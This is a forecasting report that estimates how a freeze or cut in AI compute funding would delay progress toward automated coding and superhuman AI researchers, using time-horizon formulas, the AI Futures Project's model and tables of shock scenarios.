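Under the formula from Whitfill and colleagues, this lengthens a seven-month doubling time to about 26 months. Suppose the best model can complete 16-hour tasks when spending goes flat. Reaching month-long tasks requires about 3.4 more doublings, which would take more than seven years instead of the two years expected on the old trend.

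The same calculation with newer figures starts from task length doubling every 135 days. Anthropic's spending on compute has been quadrupling each year. If computing per dollar also improves 1.4-fold a year, Anthropic's compute grows 5.6-fold a year. Freezing its budget would make that growth about five times slower and lengthen the doubling time to about 23 months. For OpenAI, whose compute spending tripled in 2026, the doubling time would be about 19 months. Going from 16-hour to month-long tasks would then take five to six and a half years instead of 15 months.

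Progress before the freeze is much faster in the newer version, but progress after it is almost as slow as in the older one. Once spending stops rising, only better chips still raise compute, and chips improve at about the same rate however quickly AI was advancing. The drop in the rate of progress is therefore larger when progress before the freeze was faster.

The figure of 1.4 could be too low. One reply to Nesov separates growth in the number of chips that factories make, about 1.3-fold a year, from improvement in each chip, about 1.2-fold a year. The combined rate of 1.56-fold would make the doubling time 20 months instead of 26. Chipmakers could also cut their profit margins if demand weakened. Nesov estimated that this could lower the cost of a training system by at most 60%, a one-time gain equal to about three years of growth at 1.4-fold.

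It could also be too high. Chips improved at that rate while AI companies were spending ever more on them, and a crash would take away some of the money that pays for the next generation.

### The case for a small effect

In his arithmetic, Nesov treats a freeze in funding as an immediate freeze in compute. Because of lead times, compute could keep growing for a year or two after spending stopped, and investors might come back if a striking new model appeared in that time.

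A fall in share prices may not reduce spending much, because the big cloud companies can fund it from their other profits. That argument has weakened now that they borrow to build.

One commenter who replied to Nesov guessed, with low confidence, that the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve if companies stopped adding compute and staff. The commenter expected companies to use their people and chips more carefully once they stopped expanding at full speed.

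The idea-production function, in which the rate of improvement halves 1/(b g) years after a freeze, can be used to check that guess. If methods had been improving threefold a year, a delay of two to three years implies a b between about 0.3 and 0.45. The guess is plausible if ideas in AI are not getting harder to find very quickly.

These arguments are mostly about timing. They give good reason to expect little visible change in the first year or two after a shock. But a five-year freeze would outlast the orders and use up the unexploited ideas. The shock would have a small effect overall only if funding returned quickly or if AI had taken over the research by then.

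### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, includes AI researchers in its model. One of its main milestones is the automated coder, which the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

In the model, research effort depends more on compute for experiments than on coding labour. Ten times as much experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold, so c, the exponent on compute, is about 0.4, while a hundred times as much coding labour only about doubles it. On these figures, growth in compute accounts for roughly 70% of the growth in research effort.

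The effect of a freeze depends heavily on its date. With settings that put the automated coder in 2030, stopping all growth in experiment and training compute at the start of 2027 delays it until 2039. The same freeze at the start of 2029 delays it only until March 2031, because most of the compute that the milestone requires is already in place by then.

The group has since moved its dates much closer. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) relies less on METR's time horizon than before, because nobody knows what length of task corresponds to an automated coder. It adds two other measures, how much AI speeds up programmers and how much revenue AI companies earn. Revenue would be a poor guide during a crash, when a price war could lower it without making the models worse.

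The larger change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Before the update, even the one who expected the superhuman researcher soonest gave only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029.

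Their main reason was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they calculate that AI has already sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of reaching that speedup by November. Several simpler extrapolations predict that the superhuman researcher will arrive between July 2027 and mid-2028.

One heavily redacted report on one company is weak evidence for so large a change. The group has also erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In the same assessment, they expected growth in training compute and human labour to slow even without a crisis.

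The November dates apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI down. If they are right, a funding shock now would come too late to change much, because most of the capacity for 2027 is already on its way. If the superhuman researcher is still several years away, a shock could delay it by years. People who disagree about how much a shock would matter therefore partly disagree about how soon the superhuman researcher will arrive.

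### Short delays and lasting cuts

A brief interruption has little effect in this model. For example, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had delayed its next model by six weeks, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "very substantial". Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

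The difference arises because Anthropic delayed only the pretraining run. Its researchers kept working and its chips kept running experiments, so the company could start the run in January with better methods than it had in December.

Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model in their own research. Lifland expects this to delay the superhuman researcher by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's forecasting model separately and estimated that superintelligence would be delayed by about four months. They explain that the delay is short because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Their result checks the calculation but not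 the forecasting model's assumptions.

A lasting reduction in research compute has a much larger effect. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies limit research on new capabilities to 15% of their compute. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the rapid acceleration they expect. Such research takes 64% of compute in their example of a company without the cap, so the cap would cut it by about three-quarters. With c at 0.4, that would leave research effort at about 56% of its former level.

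A funding cut of the same size would probably do more damage than the cap. Under the cap, the company still buys more chips every year, so 15% of its total keeps growing. It can also earn money by using the rest of its compute to serve customers. A company that lost its investors would have to give up its chips or stop buying new ones.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) suggests that growing compute can offset much of the delay from a cut in research compute. It models the period from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If compute doubles every six months and half of it goes to research, this period lasts 18 months. Halving the research share adds only about four months, for a total of 22.1, because the slower developer has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage.

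If compute stops growing at the start of that period, the same equation gives about 32 months. Freezing the total would therefore cause more than three times as much delay as halving the research share of a growing total. Gan chose his figures to illustrate competition between companies and did not estimate them from data, so the comparison is more useful than the dates.

Gan's model also treats a shock to one company differently from a shock to all of them. When one developer slows down, its rivals slow down too, but by less. If OpenAI lost its investors and Google did not, the frontier would advance almost as fast as before, and rivals might use some of OpenAI's chips and staff.

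### How AI scores on the conditions

The histories of earlier technologies suggest which of these outcomes is more likely. The table gives judgement-based scores for AI at the end of 2026 on the same seven conditions used for Moon flight, fusion, solar cells and the other technologies.

| Condition | Score for AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Other payer | Partly | Cloud companies have other profits, and China has its own developers, but a loss of confidence could affect them all |
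| Market below the frontier | Yes | OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of about $105 billion in August |
| Affordable next step | Yes, for now | A next-generation training run costs $1 billion to $10 billion, and OpenAI alone is spending about $50 billion on compute this year |
| Shared input | Partly | Phone and computer makers also pay for advanced chips, but AI drives much of the demand |
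| Skills | Mostly | Code and models would survive, but the skill of running very large clusters could fade |
| Size of the cut | Unknown | It depends on whether customers leave as well as investors |
| Existing capacity | Large | Chips are in place and more are on order, but they may be useful for only three to five years |

AI looks more like solar cells or computer chips than Moon flight, mainly because it has a market below the frontier.

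AI could slow as much as solar cells did or as little as chips did, depending on what customers want. If they switch to whichever model is best, AI developers face the same pressure to keep improving that Intel did. But a customer who only needs to summarise documents has little use for a better model, much as calculator makers had little use for cheaper solar cells. In a recession, more customers might settle for free models that trail the best ones by a few months.

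The weakest scores are for the shared input, because a crash would also hurt chipmakers, and for the other payer, because Chinese companies could not quickly replace American spending. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, so American developers would have to lose almost 90% of their compute before China had more. Chinese companies could take the lead sooner by using their chips better.

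### Three sizes of shock

A plateau could occur if investors and lenders simply stopped increasing the amount they provide each year. OpenAI spent about $2 for every $1 it earned in the third quarter, so if it lost all its outside funding but kept its customers, it would have to cut spending by roughly 50%. Anthropic, which nearly broke even, would hardly have to cut at all. A near-termination, defined here as a 90% cut, would require most customers to leave too.

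The table shows what each shock might do, depending on whether it arrives before or after AI can do most of the work of AI research. Both columns are this report's own estimates.

| Spending on compute across the industry | Before: rise in time horizon over three years | After: time from automated machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing as before | 35-fold | 18 months |
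| Plateau | 4- to 5-fold | 26 months |
| Cut by 50%, then flat | 2- to 3-fold | 35 months |
| Cut by 90%, then flat | None | 63 months |

Both columns assume that compute grows only 1.4-fold a year after the initial cut. The "before" column uses the time-horizon formula from Whitfill and colleagues, with algorithmic progress slowing gradually from 3.5-fold a year, their estimate of the recent rate. The lower figures come from setting b and c to 1, and the higher ones from setting both to 0.4, close to the AI Futures Project's value for c. The "after" column uses Gan's equation.

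A plateau before automation would slow the growth of the time horizon to about 40% to 45% of its former speed, on average, over the first three years, and slow it further after that. In the AI Futures Project's run with a freeze in 2027, progress takes four times as long. That slowdown is more severe partly because the run covers a longer period and assumes that compute stops growing completely.

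If b and c are 1, new models would barely improve in the first year after a 50% cut, because better methods would only just make up for the smaller training runs. Developers could still afford a next-generation run, so the minimum size of a useful project would not stop them, but they would have to choose between that run and the experiments that make it worthwhile.

In the "before" calculation, a 90% cut would stop the record from rising for three to four and a half years. The cut would leave OpenAI about $5 billion a year for compute, enough for one run at the lower end of the estimated range but little else. The table may be too pessimistic, because developers could keep improving an existing base model with cheaper training, and chip prices would probably fall sharply. It may also be too optimistic about the recovery, since it assumes the remaining researchers stay and keep their skills.

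The figures start from the moment compute is affected, which could be a year or more after funders leave. That delay matters most in the "after" column. If machine learning engineering were automated just as investors stopped adding money, orders already placed could keep compute growing for most of an 18-month period, and AI might surpass human scientists before the plateau took effect. A near-termination could still interrupt this progress if bankrupt companies had to give up their chips, unless a rival or a government took them over.

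AI that could do most research would also be very valuable to customers and governments, so a funding cut would be less likely at that stage.

A plateau before automation seems the most likely of these shocks. It could happen without a panic, since it requires only a limit on how fast spending can keep growing. A 90% cut is hard to imagine in a market worth $105 billion a year unless customers also lose faith in AI.
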